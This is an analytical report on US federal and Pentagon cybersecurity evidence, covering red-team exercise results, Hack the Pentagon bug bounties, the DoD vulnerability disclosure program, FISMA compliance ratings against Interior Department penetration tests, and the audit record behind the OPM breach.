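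### How much testing the Pentagon did

In fiscal 2012, DOT&E's specialists observed security tests of only three systems: the Patriot missile, a Navy dry cargo ship and the Apache Block III helicopter. In fiscal 2018, DOT&E monitored about 70 tests of 38 programs. The table gives the office's yearly counts.

| Fiscal year | Acquisition programs or systems with cyber tests | Assessments of commands and military services |
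|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 3 | 20 |
| 2013 | 21 | 12 |
| 2014 | 21 | 15 |
| 2015 | 33 | 13 |
| 2016 | 41 | 12 |
| 2017 | 30 | 12 |
| 2018 | 38 | 54 |

The rows are only roughly comparable. The figures for 2012 to 2014 count systems whose tests the office's specialists observed. The 2016 figure is the number of entries in a list that has separate entries for four parts of the F-35 fighter program. The jump to 54 assessments in 2018 is partly due to a change in what the office counted, since that total includes physical security inspections, a phishing campaign and eight sessions for sharing solutions. The counts also include systems that are not weapons, such as an Army payroll system and an electronic health record in fiscal 2015.

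That year DOT&E sorted the common weaknesses into four groups, and it found the same four in acquisition programs and in command exercises:

- passwords and other credentials that were exposed or poorly managed
- systems whose settings did not meet the department's standards
- systems without updates for known vulnerabilities
- services and trusted connections that gave an attacker a path from one system to another

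The first three are failures of routine maintenance. The fourth is harder to correct because military systems have to exchange information. In fiscal 2018, DOT&E reported that one red team's break-in at a command allowed a second red team to attack another command. Neither command could have fully prevented this by maintaining its own computers.

### Attacks on military commands

The February 2011 order requiring a realistic cyber adversary in every major exercise had little immediate effect. In fiscal 2012, DOT&E assessed all 10 combatant commands and all four services and found little evidence that they had met the order's milestones. Exercise commanders did allow more disruption than before, and about a quarter of red-team activities directly disrupted the networks. With few exceptions, red teams got into networks and systems when they had enough time, and detection rates remained low.

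In some exercises, the simulated enemy learned the locations and activities of friendly forces and suffered fewer simulated losses as a result. Nextgov's *Military cyber assault testing yields real-life data leaks, report says* (2013) presented this as personnel leaking allies' positions to adversaries, but the test office was describing the exercise's own opposing force. The finding is still important because it is one of the few from these years that connects a network intrusion to the outcome of a battle, real or simulated.

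Budget cuts then reduced the program. Commands canceled, shrank or split up the exercises needed for 8 of the 16 assessments planned for fiscal 2013, according to DOT&E, and testers completed 12 assessments. Red teams consistently got into the networks, and the office concluded that missions were at "moderate to high risk". However, most of these tests involved only local defenders, without the regional and national teams that did much of the department's network defense, so the results may have made the whole defense look weaker than it was.

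In fiscal 2014, regional defenders took part in half of the exercises, and DOT&E still judged that at least one mission in every exercise was at high risk. It based this on what the red teams could have done with their access, because the rules mostly kept them from disrupting anything. The teams usually got in through vulnerable web services or phishing emails and then spread across the network with stolen credentials. The networks met more than 85% of the relevant security standards overall, but that did not protect them well, because one weak password, particularly an administrator's, could be enough to compromise a network.

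Transportation Command, a red team target in Eligible Receiver 97, was the exception in fiscal 2014. In an exercise called Turbo Challenge, its defenders quickly detected an attacker of intermediate skill and stopped the attack before it affected the mission. The test office called this one of the few times that a command had stopped such an attacker. The command enforced strong passwords, secured its internet-facing servers, used automated scripts to review its logs and had an effective process for reporting incidents, all of which are ordinary measures.

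Elsewhere, defenders often noticed intrusions but responded too slowly or in the wrong way. In over half of that year's assessments, local defenders detected intrusions and began a response. In many cases the attacker could have moved to another machine before the response took effect. Some defenders rebooted the system or reloaded its software, which denied users a service they needed and could remove earlier security updates. In fiscal 2015, DOT&E recorded an exercise in which defenders closed the red team's access point after the team had gained another foothold. It also recorded one in which an operator noticed an odd change on a display, corrected the data and told the network defenders in time for them to stop the attack.

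From fiscal 2015, DOT&E organized red teams that could work on Pacific Command's networks all year, and Northern Command made a similar arrangement. DOT&E reported that by fiscal 2016 these teams had found serious vulnerabilities that more than a decade of short exercises had not revealed. This supports the testers' side of the argument over weapons, because the main change was that the attackers had more time. It also suggests that commands that had done well in a short exercise should not have been too confident.

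DOT&E acknowledged in fiscal 2017, however, that a five-day exercise is barely long enough to check that forces are ready for their basic missions, even without a cyberattack. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs had ordered demonstrations that commands could continue their critical missions during a major cyberattack, but six years later the office had seen few of them.

### Networks that became harder to enter

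DOT&E had reported since fiscal 2010 that red teams were finding it harder to get in, but for several years the difference was small. In fiscal 2012 the teams said they needed modestly more effort, and they still nearly always succeeded. The evidence was better in fiscal 2015, when DOT&E could describe particular attacks that failed. In one exercise, the red team's publicly available attack tools no longer worked, and it needed more advanced tools from two outside developers to get past the defenses. Some other networks allowed only approved applications to run, which stopped the red team from spreading. Phishing was less successful where administrators had disabled links in emails.

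In fiscal 2016 DOT&E reviewed the previous seven years and found that some programs and networks had recently, for the first time, defended effectively against red teams imitating attackers of limited skill. Networks with current updates and correct settings could usually withstand such attacks. But teams imitating moderately skilled attackers, or even weaker ones, still routinely got into the department's networks and worked there undetected for long periods. Defenses had improved mostly at the network's outer boundary, and an attacker who got past that boundary still had considerable freedom.

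According to DOT&E, defenders also became more likely to notice red teams from fiscal 2014 through 2016, though the public reports give no detection rates. Defenders were much more likely to notice a team that had to bring its own tools. Red teams preferred to use stolen credentials and the administrators' own software, which looks much like normal work.

Network size also mattered. The successful defenses the office observed were in small networks, such as those at the headquarters of combatant commands, which typically had at least one defender for every few hundred user accounts. Red teams found it easy to operate undetected on the Air Force's main network, which had about 800,000 users. At one defender per 300 accounts, a network of that size would need nearly 2,700 defenders. Headquarters networks may also have had more experienced staff, so the ratio is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

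By fiscal 2018, DOT&E was seeing more cases in which red teams struggled to gain or keep access. It attributed this partly to better defenses and partly to the teams' lack of time to prepare. The Army's main red team took part in more than 200 events that year. It met its goals for imitating an attacker in most of them, but increasingly needed more time to reach its objectives. Red teams were also losing their most experienced members to private employers, had little time or money to develop new tools, and were unavailable for several assessments. Some of the apparent improvement in defenses may therefore have come from red teams being less capable or having less time.

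Repairs that testers have verified are more convincing evidence of progress. A fiscal 2018 assessment of one major command found several vulnerabilities that could have affected its missions. The command's leaders reported the problem to the Pentagon themselves and made repairs a top priority. Within 60 days, the command had fixed all of these vulnerabilities and the assessment team had verified the fixes.

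## Hack the Pentagon and the vulnerability disclosure program, 2016 to 2026

Red teams reached only a few dozen programs and commands a year. In 2016 the Defense Department began inviting members of the public to look for flaws too, first in a paid contest called Hack the Pentagon and then through a permanent reporting program. The public has since submitted tens of thousands of reports, but its role is much narrower than a red team's.

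### How a bounty works

Breaking into a government computer without permission is a federal crime, so the organizer of a bug bounty must first give participants legal permission. The organizer lists the systems they may attack and the techniques they may use. Reviewers then sort the reports and throw out duplicates and mistakes. The first person to report a flaw normally gets the payment.

The Pentagon also vets participants. According to the U.S. Army's *Latest Hack the Army bug bounty wraps up, increasing network security*, all of the department's bounties require background checks, and those on internal systems also require citizenship checks. Participants in most internal bounties must connect through a virtual private network (VPN), so that system owners can monitor them and tell them apart from real intruders. This precaution is sensible, but it makes such a bounty a poor test of whether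 defenders can detect an intruder.

A standing disclosure program makes a similar legal promise to anyone who reports a flaw in good faith. It has no closing date and pays no rewards.

### The 2016 pilot

The Hack the Pentagon contest ran from April 18 to May 12, 2016, and covered five public websites, including defense.gov. HackerOne, the company that hosted it, helped recruit participants. The Department of Defense's *"Hack the Pentagon" Fact Sheet* (2016) counts 1,410 participants and 1,189 reports, of which 138 (12%) described valid flaws that were not duplicates. The first report arrived after 13 minutes, though it may not have been valid.

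Most of the people who signed up found nothing to report. More than 250 submitted at least one report, according to Defense Secretary Ash Carter's remarks in the Belfer Center's *Pentagon's First Bug Bounty Exceeded All Expectations*. Dark Reading's *'Hack The Pentagon' Paid 117 Hackers Who Found Bugs In DoD Websites* reported that the department paid 117 people between $100 and $15,000 each.

The pilot cost $150,000, or roughly $1,090 per valid flaw, and about half of the money went to the hackers. The U.S. Digital Service's *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites* estimates that a similar audit by an outside firm would have cost $1 million and might still have covered less. The Digital Service helped run the pilot, so it was not a neutral judge. An auditor can also list what it examined and found sound, but nobody knows which parts of the five websites the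 pilot's participants ignored.

Dark Reading reported that the department fixed most of the flaws within two days, and a little over a month after the contest, Carter said it had fixed all 138. This is a much better record than that of the weapons program that had corrected 1 of 20 known vulnerabilities, but websites are far easier to update than weapons.

### Beyond public websites

The department then signed two contracts so that its components could run their own bounties. According to the U.S. Digital Service's *Hack the Pentagon* (2017), HackerOne's contract covered public websites, while Synack's covered sensitive internal systems and used a smaller group of highly vetted researchers.

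The Army went first, with a contest on its recruiting websites from November 30 to December 21, 2016. The 371 registered researchers reported 118 flaws that the department had not known about. The most serious finding combined two of them. A researcher started at goarmy.com, the Army's public recruiting site, and reached an internal Pentagon website that normally requires special credentials, according to HackerOne's *Hack The Army Results Are In*. The Army had mistakenly left open a proxy, a server that relays traffic between networks, and he got in through it. The internal system also had a flaw. HackerOne considered neither flaw particularly interesting alone, and the researcher did not know he had reached an internal network.

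Federal News Network reported that he did this without triggering any warnings to the Army's cyber defenders. This detail is valuable because bounties rarely produce evidence about detection, but it covers only one person using one route. He did not explore the internal network, as a red team would have, and the defenders might have noticed him if he had.

The first Synack contest opened on January 11, 2017. Its target, an internal system that moves files between sensitive networks, was much closer to what an enemy would want to control. Eighty researchers spent a total of more than 2,500 hours on it and found what the Digital Service called "extremely critical issues". The Digital Service did not describe the issues or publish how many there were. The Air Force opened its own contest on public websites in May 2017.

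US Cyber Command's bug bounty, Hack the Proxy, tested the proxies, VPNs and virtual desktops between the internet and the department's internal networks. Participants found 1 critical flaw, 9 of high severity and 21 of medium or low severity, according to HSToday's *Cyber Command's Bug Bounty Program Uncovers More Than 30 Vulnerabilities*. The 31 flaws amount to less than a quarter of the pilot's total, but a VPN flaw can let an attacker into an internal network, which many website flaws do not.

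The Defense Digital Service, the unit that ran these contests, has since closed. Its bounty work passed to the DoD Cyber Crime Center, a forensics and security organization within the Air Force. The center's *2025 Annual Report* records a request for Hack the Pentagon funding in the fiscal 2028 budget plan.

### The permanent program

The Cyber Crime Center runs the disclosure program, which the Defense Department launched in November 2016 after the Hack the Pentagon pilot. The department's instruction on vulnerability management, 8531.01, makes the center the single point of contact for outside researchers. The program at first covered only public websites. In January 2021 the department expanded it to all of its publicly accessible information systems, according to the DoD Cyber Crime Center's *Vulnerability Disclosure Program*.

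The center's *2024 Annual Report* notes that this formally includes weapon systems and industrial controls, but outsiders can test only what they can reach. The most common problems reported in the center's monthly bulletin, *Bug Bytes April 2026*, were typical of web applications, such as exposed information and weak access controls.

The center's April bulletin gives a headline total of 59,698 "vulnerabilities since launch", but this counts reports, and the center had processed only 33,086 actionable ones. About 45% of the reports were not confirmed flaws that someone had to fix. The actionable total is also hard to interpret, because it rose by 1,251 between the center's *Bug Bytes February 2026* and the April bulletin, while the program received only 717 new reports. The center may have reclassified older reports or cleared a backlog.

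The number of reports has also varied greatly over time. The table's first three rows come from The Record's interview with Melissa Vice, the program's director. The 2023 figure is the average of the monthly counts in the center's *Bug Bytes July 2023* and *Bug Bytes December 2023*. Later figures come from the center's annual reports and its April 2026 bulletin.

| Period | Average reports per month |
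|---|---|
| Before the pandemic | about 300 |
| Fiscal 2020 | 900 to 1,200 |
| Fiscal 2021 | about 2,000 |
| 2023 | 363 |
| 2024 | 379 |
| 2025 | 380 |
| January to April 2026 | 316 |

Vice attributed the surge to the pandemic shutting hackers in their homes. That fits fiscal 2020. The wider scope probably contributed in fiscal 2021, when it took effect and gave researchers many new systems to examine. The surge is not evidence that the Pentagon's networks suddenly became several times less secure, nor is the later fall evidence that they improved.

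Few reports concern serious flaws. In April 2026, reviewers judged 60% of them unactionable and roughly one in twenty critical or high in severity.

### Reports written with AI

AI tools might have pushed the numbers up again. In July 2026 the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported that the volume of vulnerability reports produced with AI was overwhelming software maintainers, who have to deal with each one. The White House launched a vulnerability clearinghouse called Gold Eagle that month. Outside experts thought the government had promised too much, but they saw some value in Gold Eagle as a guide to which flaws to fix first (Geller, 2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*).

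The Pentagon's program had no such surge through April 2026 and received fewer reports per month than in 2025. Reviewers rejected about 60% of reports in both February and April 2026, which was not unusual, since they rejected 55% in July 2023 and 66% in December 2023. The bulletins do not count AI-assisted reports separately, so researchers may be using AI heavily without sending in more reports. AI may also be less useful to outsiders on most Pentagon systems, because many AI tools work best when they can read a program's source code, which outsiders don't have for those systems.

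A steady count of reported flaws is weak evidence that few remain. In September 2026 Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who commands the Pentagon's cyber defense, warned that decades of delayed maintenance had left its networks in "potential peril" (Lawrence, 2026, *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in 'potential peril'*).

### Repairs and the program for contractors

Vice told AFCEA, a professional association for military communications, that the center passes each report to the system's owner, who has seven days to deal with a critical flaw, 21 days for a medium one and 60 for a low one. The center's annual reports for 2024 and 2025 don't give the share of owners who met these deadlines.

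The evidence on repairs is better for defense contractors. When the DoD Cyber Crime Center processed its 50,000th report, it said that its pilot program for contractors had drawn 1,019 reports and led to more than 400 fixes. The center opened a permanent program in June 2024. Contractors join voluntarily and choose which of their public web systems to submit, so the results are weak evidence about companies that did not join or systems that participants left out.

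This program received 231 reports in 2025, of which 128 were actionable, according to the center's *Defense Industrial Base Vulnerability Disclosure Program (DIB-VDP)* (2026). The center checks the repairs and recorded 128 successful fixes and 29 unsuccessful attempts, a failure rate of nearly one in five, even though the companies had volunteered for testing. An organization that closes a case as soon as the owner reports a fix would miss such failures.

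Participation in the contractor program may be falling. The center's *Myte Byte April 2026* counts 1,054 reports since launch but only 8 in that month. In 2025 there were 231, so most of the reports probably came in the program's first six months.

The center's estimates of the money saved are much less credible than its counts. Its 2024 report credits its efforts with saving contractors about $475 billion in potential costs, without explaining the calculation. For 2025, the center estimated that the contractor program avoided $2 million in losses if companies caught the breaches early and $97.7 million in the worst case. The 2024 figure is nearly 5,000 times that worst case. Both 2025 estimates also assume that someone would have exploited every flaw once a year.

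CISA runs a comparable reporting platform for civilian agencies. The Record reported that the platform received 7,058 submissions in 2023, of which 1,094 were valid, and that agencies fixed 872 flaws. The valid share was 15%, close to the 12% in the Hack the Pentagon pilot but far below the Pentagon program's 55% since launch. Different rules for what counts as valid could explain much of the gap with the Pentagon program, so the gap is not good evidence that the Pentagon attracts better researchers or has weaker websites.

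### Flaw counts as evidence

A valid report proves that a system had a specific flaw and that an outsider could find it. Repairing public websites should close some of the routes that attackers use, because red teams in the fiscal 2014 exercises usually got in through vulnerable web services or phishing emails. Outsiders also look in places that an ordinary scan may not cover. In February 2026, for example, researchers found old database files, some possibly containing personal information, in internet archives that had saved copies of Pentagon sites.

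A count of such reports is much harder to interpret because it depends on how many people are looking, how long they look and which systems they are allowed to test. The center does not publish the hours its researchers spend. A total also does not reflect severity. The route from goarmy.com to an internal network probably counted as only two of the Army's 118.

The larger gap is that the disclosure program does not test what happens after a break-in. In April 2026 the center praised a researcher who had found an unsecured interface that gave out usernames and password hashes, which are scrambled versions of passwords, including some for administrator accounts. The program had fully succeeded at that point, because the owner could now close the leak. A red team would have tried to use the passwords to get in, then gone on to test the defenders and the effect on the mission.

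## Federal compliance ratings compared with test results

Red teams and bounty participants test only a small part of the federal government's computers. For most of the rest, officials rely on an authorization for each system and a yearly rating of each agency. Inspectors general have sometimes run test attacks on systems in the agencies they rate, so a few ratings can be compared with test results.

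### Authorization to operate

Before an agency uses a federal system, a senior official is supposed to sign an authorization to operate. The agency first decides how much harm it would suffer if the system failed or its data leaked, and uses that rating to select a baseline set of security controls from a catalog published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Staff write a security plan that lists each control and who is responsible for it. Assessors then check whether the controls are in place, work as intended and have the desired effect, and the official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The agency records known weaknesses in a plan with deadlines for addressing them, and must keep testing the controls after the system goes live.

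Cloud services go through an extra step, FedRAMP, in which an independent assessor checks the cloud company's controls. The agency remains responsible for its share, such as deciding who gets an account.

An authorization is therefore a decision to accept a risk, and its soundness depends on the assessment behind it. Some agencies struggle to keep authorizations current. FCW's *IG dings State Department's information security program in annual report* (2022) describes an audit that found weaknesses in eight of nine areas. The inspector general urged the department to make sure all its systems were authorized, which implies that some were not. GRIP's *Fed OIG downgrades CFPB cybersecurity assessment to second-lowest level* reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau dropped to the second-lowest rating in 2025, partly because it had let authorizations lapse.

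### The yearly rating

FISMA requires an inspector general or outside auditor to evaluate each agency's security program every year. Evaluators answer a common set of questions, assigning one of five maturity levels for each. The White House budget office (OMB) published 20 core questions and 5 supplemental ones in its *FY 2025 Inspector General FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025), and Treasury OIG (2026) used the same 25 for fiscal 2026.

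| Level | What it means |
|---|---|
| 1. Ad hoc | The agency has no formal policy and reacts to events as they come |
| 2. Defined | The agency has a written policy but does not follow it consistently |
| 3. Consistently implemented | Staff follow the policy, but the agency lacks measures of whether it works |
| 4. Managed and measurable | The agency measures whether the policy works and makes changes as a result |
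| 5. Optimized | The policy is fully established, and the agency regularly updates it as threats and technology change |

A program counts as effective at Level 4. In fiscal 2022 this required most of the core answers to be at Level 4, but in fiscal 2023 it required the average to be at Level 4. An agency does not have to withstand an attack to reach Level 4, although for some questions auditors look for exercises that would show whether a control works.

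GAO counted 8 of 23 large civilian agencies with effective information security programs in fiscal 2022, up from 5 the year before, according to FEDweek's *GAO Calls FISMA Implementation ‘Mostly Ineffective’*. Some agencies and inspectors general told GAO that certain rating questions were not useful. ExecutiveGov reported that GAO wanted OMB to revise the questions to better account for risk, staffing and agency size.

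Ratings for fiscal 2025 were also mixed. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reached Level 4 overall and on 19 of 25 questions, according to EPA OIG (2026). The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) averaged 3.13 on the core questions, and HUD OIG rated it Level 3. FedScoop reported that the Small Business Administration fell below the federal baseline in nine of ten areas.

### Password cracking at the Interior Department

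The Interior Department, which manages the national parks and other federal land, offers the best public comparison. Its Office of Inspector General (OIG) hired the accounting firm KPMG to produce the yearly ratings, while OIG staff attacked the department's systems. KPMG rated the security program not effective in fiscal 2021, 2022 and 2023, with most areas at Level 3. The OIG's attacks also exposed serious weaknesses, so the tests agreed with the overall ratings, though the two differed on particular controls.

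The first was how people log in. Systems normally store passwords as hashes. Someone who obtains the hashes can guess passwords on a separate computer, where failed guesses don't lock the account. Cracking software hashes likely passwords and looks for matches. In a 2023 report, the Interior Department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) concluded that the department's passwords were easy to crack and that its complexity rules were inadequate. A compliance check can easily miss this problem, because a password like "Summer2021!" has a capital letter, digits and a symbol, but cracking software would probably try it early.

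The office also criticized a lack of multifactor authentication, which requires something besides a password, such as a smart card, so a cracked password is usually not enough to log in. But KPMG had given the department Level 4 for strong login methods in fiscal 2021, for both ordinary users and administrators, according to Interior Department OIG's *Independent Auditors’ Performance Audit Report on the U.S. Department of the Interior* (2022). KPMG wrote that all ordinary users relied on strong authentication for "applicable" systems. That word may explain part of the conflict, because some systems could have accepted a password alone without counting as applicable.

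KPMG again rated the same two answers Level 4 in fiscal 2023. The inspector general had made seven recommendations after the password test, and the office's website has since listed two as open.

### Data theft from an Interior Department cloud system

The second test, described in the Interior Department OIG's *The U.S. Department of the Interior Needs To Better Protect Data Stored* (2024), was of a cloud system that held sensitive personal information on tens of thousands of federal employees. The department considered the system a high-value asset, meaning its loss would seriously damage the department's work, and had authorized it to operate for several years.

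The testers worked for a week on a copy of the system with the same security controls. They started from a virtual machine inside the copy, with an ordinary user's account, and installed no extra tools. They then tried to send out batches of 100, 1,000 or 10,000 fictitious personal records, built to look real to the department's security software. The department was free to cut off the testers' computer, which would have ended the test.

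The testers made more than 100 attempts to take data, and the software meant to stop data theft blocked none of them. The department's analysts did not recognize any as an attack. In the last attempt, the testers deliberately tried to set off an alarm and still took a gigabyte of data. In total, they took more than 30 million records. At 10,000 records per batch, a hundred attempts would yield only a million, so they probably took most of the records in the last attempt.

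One defense that worked well was blocking connections to known malicious sites. The testers also imitated an infected computer trying to contact these sites dozens of times, and the department or CISA blocked every attempt.

The table compares these results with KPMG's ratings. Most of the ratings come from the Interior Department OIG's *Independent Auditors’ Performance Audit Report on the U.S. Department of the Interior* (2024), which covers fiscal 2023. The rating for internet connections is from fiscal 2021.

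| Control | KPMG's rating | Result of the attack test |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing data theft | Level 3 | The software blocked none of more than 100 attempts |
| Authorizing and reassessing systems | Level 4 | The department had never done the required regular tests of this system's data-theft controls |
| Detecting and analyzing incidents | Level 2 | Analysts noticed none of the attempts |
| Routing traffic through trusted internet connections | Level 4 | The department or CISA blocked every contact with a known malicious site |

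The ratings for incident detection and internet connections fit the test results. The rating for data theft is harder to judge. KPMG wrote that the department checked outgoing traffic for personal information and blocked suspected malicious traffic, but the testers found it failing to do this. KPMG had used almost the same words two years earlier, so they probably came from the standard description of Level 3 and not from observing the software. Level 3 also means that the agency lacks measures of whether a control works, so the rating did not prove that the software could stop data theft. KPMG recommended data-theft exercises because those measures were missing.

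The Level 4 rating for authorizations is more troubling because it is supposed to mean that the department uses the results of control assessments to keep its authorizations current. On one of its most important systems, the department had skipped the relevant tests for years. KPMG may not have examined that system. It reviewed a selection of systems from 11 bureaus and offices, and the public version of its audit does not name them.

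The testers began inside the system, so the test did not show whether an outsider could have broken in. They also chose the system for its importance, so it may not be typical. They used well-known methods and an account with no special privileges, so a less skilled intruder could probably have done the same, although the inspector general described the exercise as imitating a sophisticated adversary.

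An earlier attack on the department's wireless networks had been "highly successful", according to The Hill's *Interior Department watchdog ‘highly successful’ at hacking agency’s networks*. The inspector general concluded that the department did not keep inventories of these networks or regularly test their security. The cloud testers later found the same lack of regular testing.

These cases come from one department, so they can't show how well ratings predict test results across the government. Showing that would require ratings and comparable attack results for many named agencies. CISA did not name the civilian agency in its SILENTSHIELD red-team assessment, so outsiders can't look up its rating. There are many published accounts of attacks on the Pentagon, but little public information about its rating. The DoW inspector general's July 2026 advisory, *The DoW's FY 2025 Compliance with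 the Federal Information Security Modernization Act*, does not give the department's overall FISMA rating.

### Why ratings and test results differ

Auditors often check whether a control exists and whether staff follow the procedure for it, but these checks don't show whether the control works. The Interior Department had bought software to prevent data theft and assigned responsibility for it, but the software did not recognize common methods of theft. GAO had found the same problem among weapons officials, some of whom could list their controls but had no test results. Attacking the control, as the testers did, can show whether it works, but this takes skilled people and can disrupt a working system.

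Combining answers into one rating also hides weak points. In fiscal 2021 KPMG rated Interior's identity and access management at Level 4 because five of its eight answers were at that level, although the answer on managing administrators' accounts was at Level 2. An intruder who has cracked one ordinary password would want an administrator's account next, and an agency could score well on the other seven questions and still fail to stop the intruder from getting one.

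Agencies whose programs are rated effective can also have weaker areas. The Department of Homeland Security earned an effective rating for fiscal 2022 although its ability to detect problems was at Level 3, HSToday reported. The EPA's Office of Inspector General found weaknesses in preventing data loss at an agency it rated Level 4 overall. The overall ratings don't identify these weaker areas, though neither finding proves that an attack would have succeeded.

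An average over many systems can similarly hide one badly protected system. Rating the most important systems separately would help. In November 2026, GAO recommended that the Department of Agriculture document the maturity of each of its high-value assets under CISA's model for "zero trust", an approach in which a system checks every request for access instead of trusting anyone already inside the network.

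In 2015 the Interior Department's inspector general recommended a ban on buying cloud services with government purchase cards, because such purchases bypassed security checks. The department issued a policy and the inspector general closed the recommendation, but nothing enforced the policy at the point of sale. Between January 2016 and April 2022, employees made 2,352 card payments to cloud vendors, 2,118 of them before the department relaxed the ban in 2021.

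After the data-theft test, the inspector general set a better standard, under which the main repair will count as complete only when the office's own testers have attacked the controls again and found that they work.

Ratings can also be too harsh. When one Interior bureau could not produce its records on software inventory in time, KPMG judged the control ineffective. The bureau may still have had a good inventory. Missing records are a management problem, but they are weak evidence that an attacker could get in.

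### What compliance work finds

The cloud testers examined a single system for a week. Audits cover much more ground and find some problems that a red team would struggle to discover. In the purchase-card review, for example, seven of eight recent purchases sampled had not been registered with the office that oversees cloud services. An unregistered system may never go through authorization or appear in the yearly audit, and a red team is unlikely to be sent to test it. The payments averaged about $284 and many recurred monthly, so the number of separate services was probably far below 2,352.

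KPMG also did some technical testing. In fiscal 2023 it scanned one Interior system and found ten critical or high-risk flaws that the responsible bureau had not fixed within the required 30 days. One critical flaw was 321 days overdue. Managers fixed all ten after KPMG reported them. On another system, KPMG found eight overdue flaws and confirmed repairs to four. A red team might have used one of these flaws and ignored the others.

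Audits also make someone answerable for each weakness. KPMG made 60 recommendations in fiscal 2021, 24 in fiscal 2022 (according to the Interior Department OIG's summary for that year), and 29 in fiscal 2023. Each had a target date for correction. The drop from 60 is poor evidence of improvement because the questions changed between those years. But Congress and later auditors can check whether the listed recommendations were carried out. Such warnings can be important. For example, auditors had criticized the Office of Personnel Management before its 2015 breach.

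A low rating is a good reason to look for security weaknesses, and the detailed findings often suggest where to start. A high rating is weaker evidence that an agency is secure, particularly if nobody has attacked the controls that protect its most valuable data.

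## Whether earlier findings predicted the OPM and SolarWinds intrusions

After a major intrusion, investigators can usually find an old report that criticized the victim's security. Two of the most serious known intrusions into the US government are good tests of whether such reports predict intrusions. In 2014 and 2015, attackers stole security-clearance files from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency. In 2020, attackers got into several agencies through an update containing malicious code for software made by the company SolarWinds.

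A warning should count as a successful prediction only if it named a specific weakness before the intrusion, the attackers used that weakness, and the warning distinguished the victim from agencies that were not breached. A finding that applied to nearly every agency could be accurate and worth acting on, but nobody could have used it to tell which agency would be breached.

The third condition is hard to apply because an agency with no known breach may have one it has not found. OPM would have seemed unbreached at the start of 2014, but the House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016) dates the first known access to its network to July 2012, based on malware that investigators found in 2015.

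### The thefts from OPM

In March 2014, OPM learned that a third party had found a data breach on its network. ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, says in its *Cyber Aware Case Study* that OPM watched the intruder to understand the threat better. Meanwhile, the intruder copied documents about the systems that held background investigations, which the government conducts before granting security clearances. A witness told the committee that these documents would help anyone seeking the investigation files, because they showed how the systems were built and might contain account and machine names.

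On May 7, an attacker used a background-investigation contractor's login to establish a second foothold. At a hearing published as the House Oversight Committee's *OPM Data Breach* (2015), Representative Elijah Cummings quoted OPM's director as saying the contractor was KeyPoint. OPM expelled the first intruder on May 27 but did not know about the second foothold.

The attackers took the background files from the network in July and August 2014. In December, they took personnel records from an Interior Department data center that stored them for OPM, and in about March 2015 they took fingerprint data. OPM reported suspicious traffic to the government's emergency response team in April 2015, more than eleven months after the attackers gained their second foothold. The stolen background files covered about 21.5 million people, and the personnel records covered 4.2 million.

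### What OPM's auditors had found

OPM's inspector general issued the *Federal Information Security Management Act Audit FY 2014* (2014) on November 12, 2014, about three months after the main theft, that of the background files. The draft, dated September 18, also came after that theft. The audit could have served as a warning only about the later thefts, so any prediction of the main one has to come from earlier audits.

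Michael Esser, an assistant inspector general at OPM, described his office's earlier findings to Congress in *Statement of Michael R. Esser* (2015). The dates in the table come from his testimony and from the labels auditors put on recommendations they carried over from earlier years.

| Finding | Year raised | Did the attackers use it? |
|---|---|---|
| OPM did not test every system's security controls each year | Fiscal 2008 | Unknown |
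| No central office managed security | Fiscal 2009 | Not directly, but it helps explain why other weaknesses lasted |
| Authorizations to operate were missing or poor | Fiscal 2010, dropped in 2012, back in 2014 | No direct evidence |
| Major applications did not require a smart card | Fiscal 2012 | Very probably |
| OPM had no complete inventory of servers, databases and network devices | Fiscal 2014 | Possibly |
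| The central monitoring tool received data from only about 80% of major systems | Fiscal 2014 | Possibly |

The auditors considered the missing authorizations the most serious problem. In fiscal 2014, 11 of OPM's 47 major systems were operating without valid authorization. Two of the 11 belonged to the office that handled background investigations, and another two hosted over 65% of the systems that OPM ran itself. The auditors recommended that OPM consider shutting down unauthorized systems, but OPM did not shut any down.

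This finding concerned the right part of the agency, but a missing authorization does not itself let attackers in, and the overdue assessment might not have revealed the weakness they used. The finding was also a poor predictor because auditors dropped it in fiscal 2012, the year of the first known access, and the problem grew after the breach. OPM paused its authorization work while it rebuilt its network, and the number of unauthorized systems rose to as many as 23, according to the fiscal 2015 audit results quoted in *OPM OIG Audit Finds Significant Problems Remain* (Dissent, 2015). This increase came while OPM was strengthening its login checks.

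The incomplete inventory is a more plausible contributor, because defenders can't search machines they don't know about. Some of OPM's vulnerability scans failed because the tools lacked the right credentials, and some servers were never scanned. The monitoring tool produced so many false alarms that analysts had a backlog. Any of these problems might explain why OPM missed the second foothold, but the committee's timeline does not place that foothold on an unlisted or unmonitored machine. The auditors did not label their recommendation for a full inventory as repeated from an earlier year, so it may have been new in November 2014.

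### The stolen login

The earlier finding about logins best matches the OPM intrusion. The White House budget office had required all federal systems to use smart cards as well as passwords by the start of fiscal 2012, but at the end of fiscal 2014, none of OPM's 47 major applications required a card.

According to Krebs on Security (2016), the House committee concluded that the two-factor authentication OPM adopted for remote logins in early 2015 would have stopped the intruder's continued access if OPM had adopted it sooner. ODNI reached the same conclusion. But the committee acknowledged that it was not entirely clear how and when the attackers first got in, so no audit finding can be firmly matched to the original entry.

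The auditors may even have missed the most important gap. In 2014 they reported that OPM's virtual private network, its main route for remote access, already required a smart card and a password. This is hard to reconcile with the committee's date of early 2015 for that requirement, unless contractors had another route or an exemption. If the committee was right, the auditors approved this control before it was fully in place. They described checking that each account belonged to one person, but not trying to log in without a card. A penetration tester could have tried this with an ordinary contractor's password.

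Sources also conflict on logins inside the agency. The auditors found that by the end of fiscal 2014, over 95% of OPM's workstations required a card to reach the network. But the House report put the share of people who needed only a password at 99%, according to Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016). The figures may refer to different dates. They may also measure different things, since a workstation can require a card while the user's account still accepts a password elsewhere. If so, the auditors' figure was a poor measure of protection against stolen passwords, because a thief needs only one route that accepts the password.

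Stronger login requirements might not have ended the intrusion once malware was in place. The committee dates the fingerprint theft to about March 26, 2015, which may have been after OPM adopted two-factor authentication for remote logins. The login finding best fits the events of spring 2014, when requiring a card to log in could have made the contractor's password much less useful.

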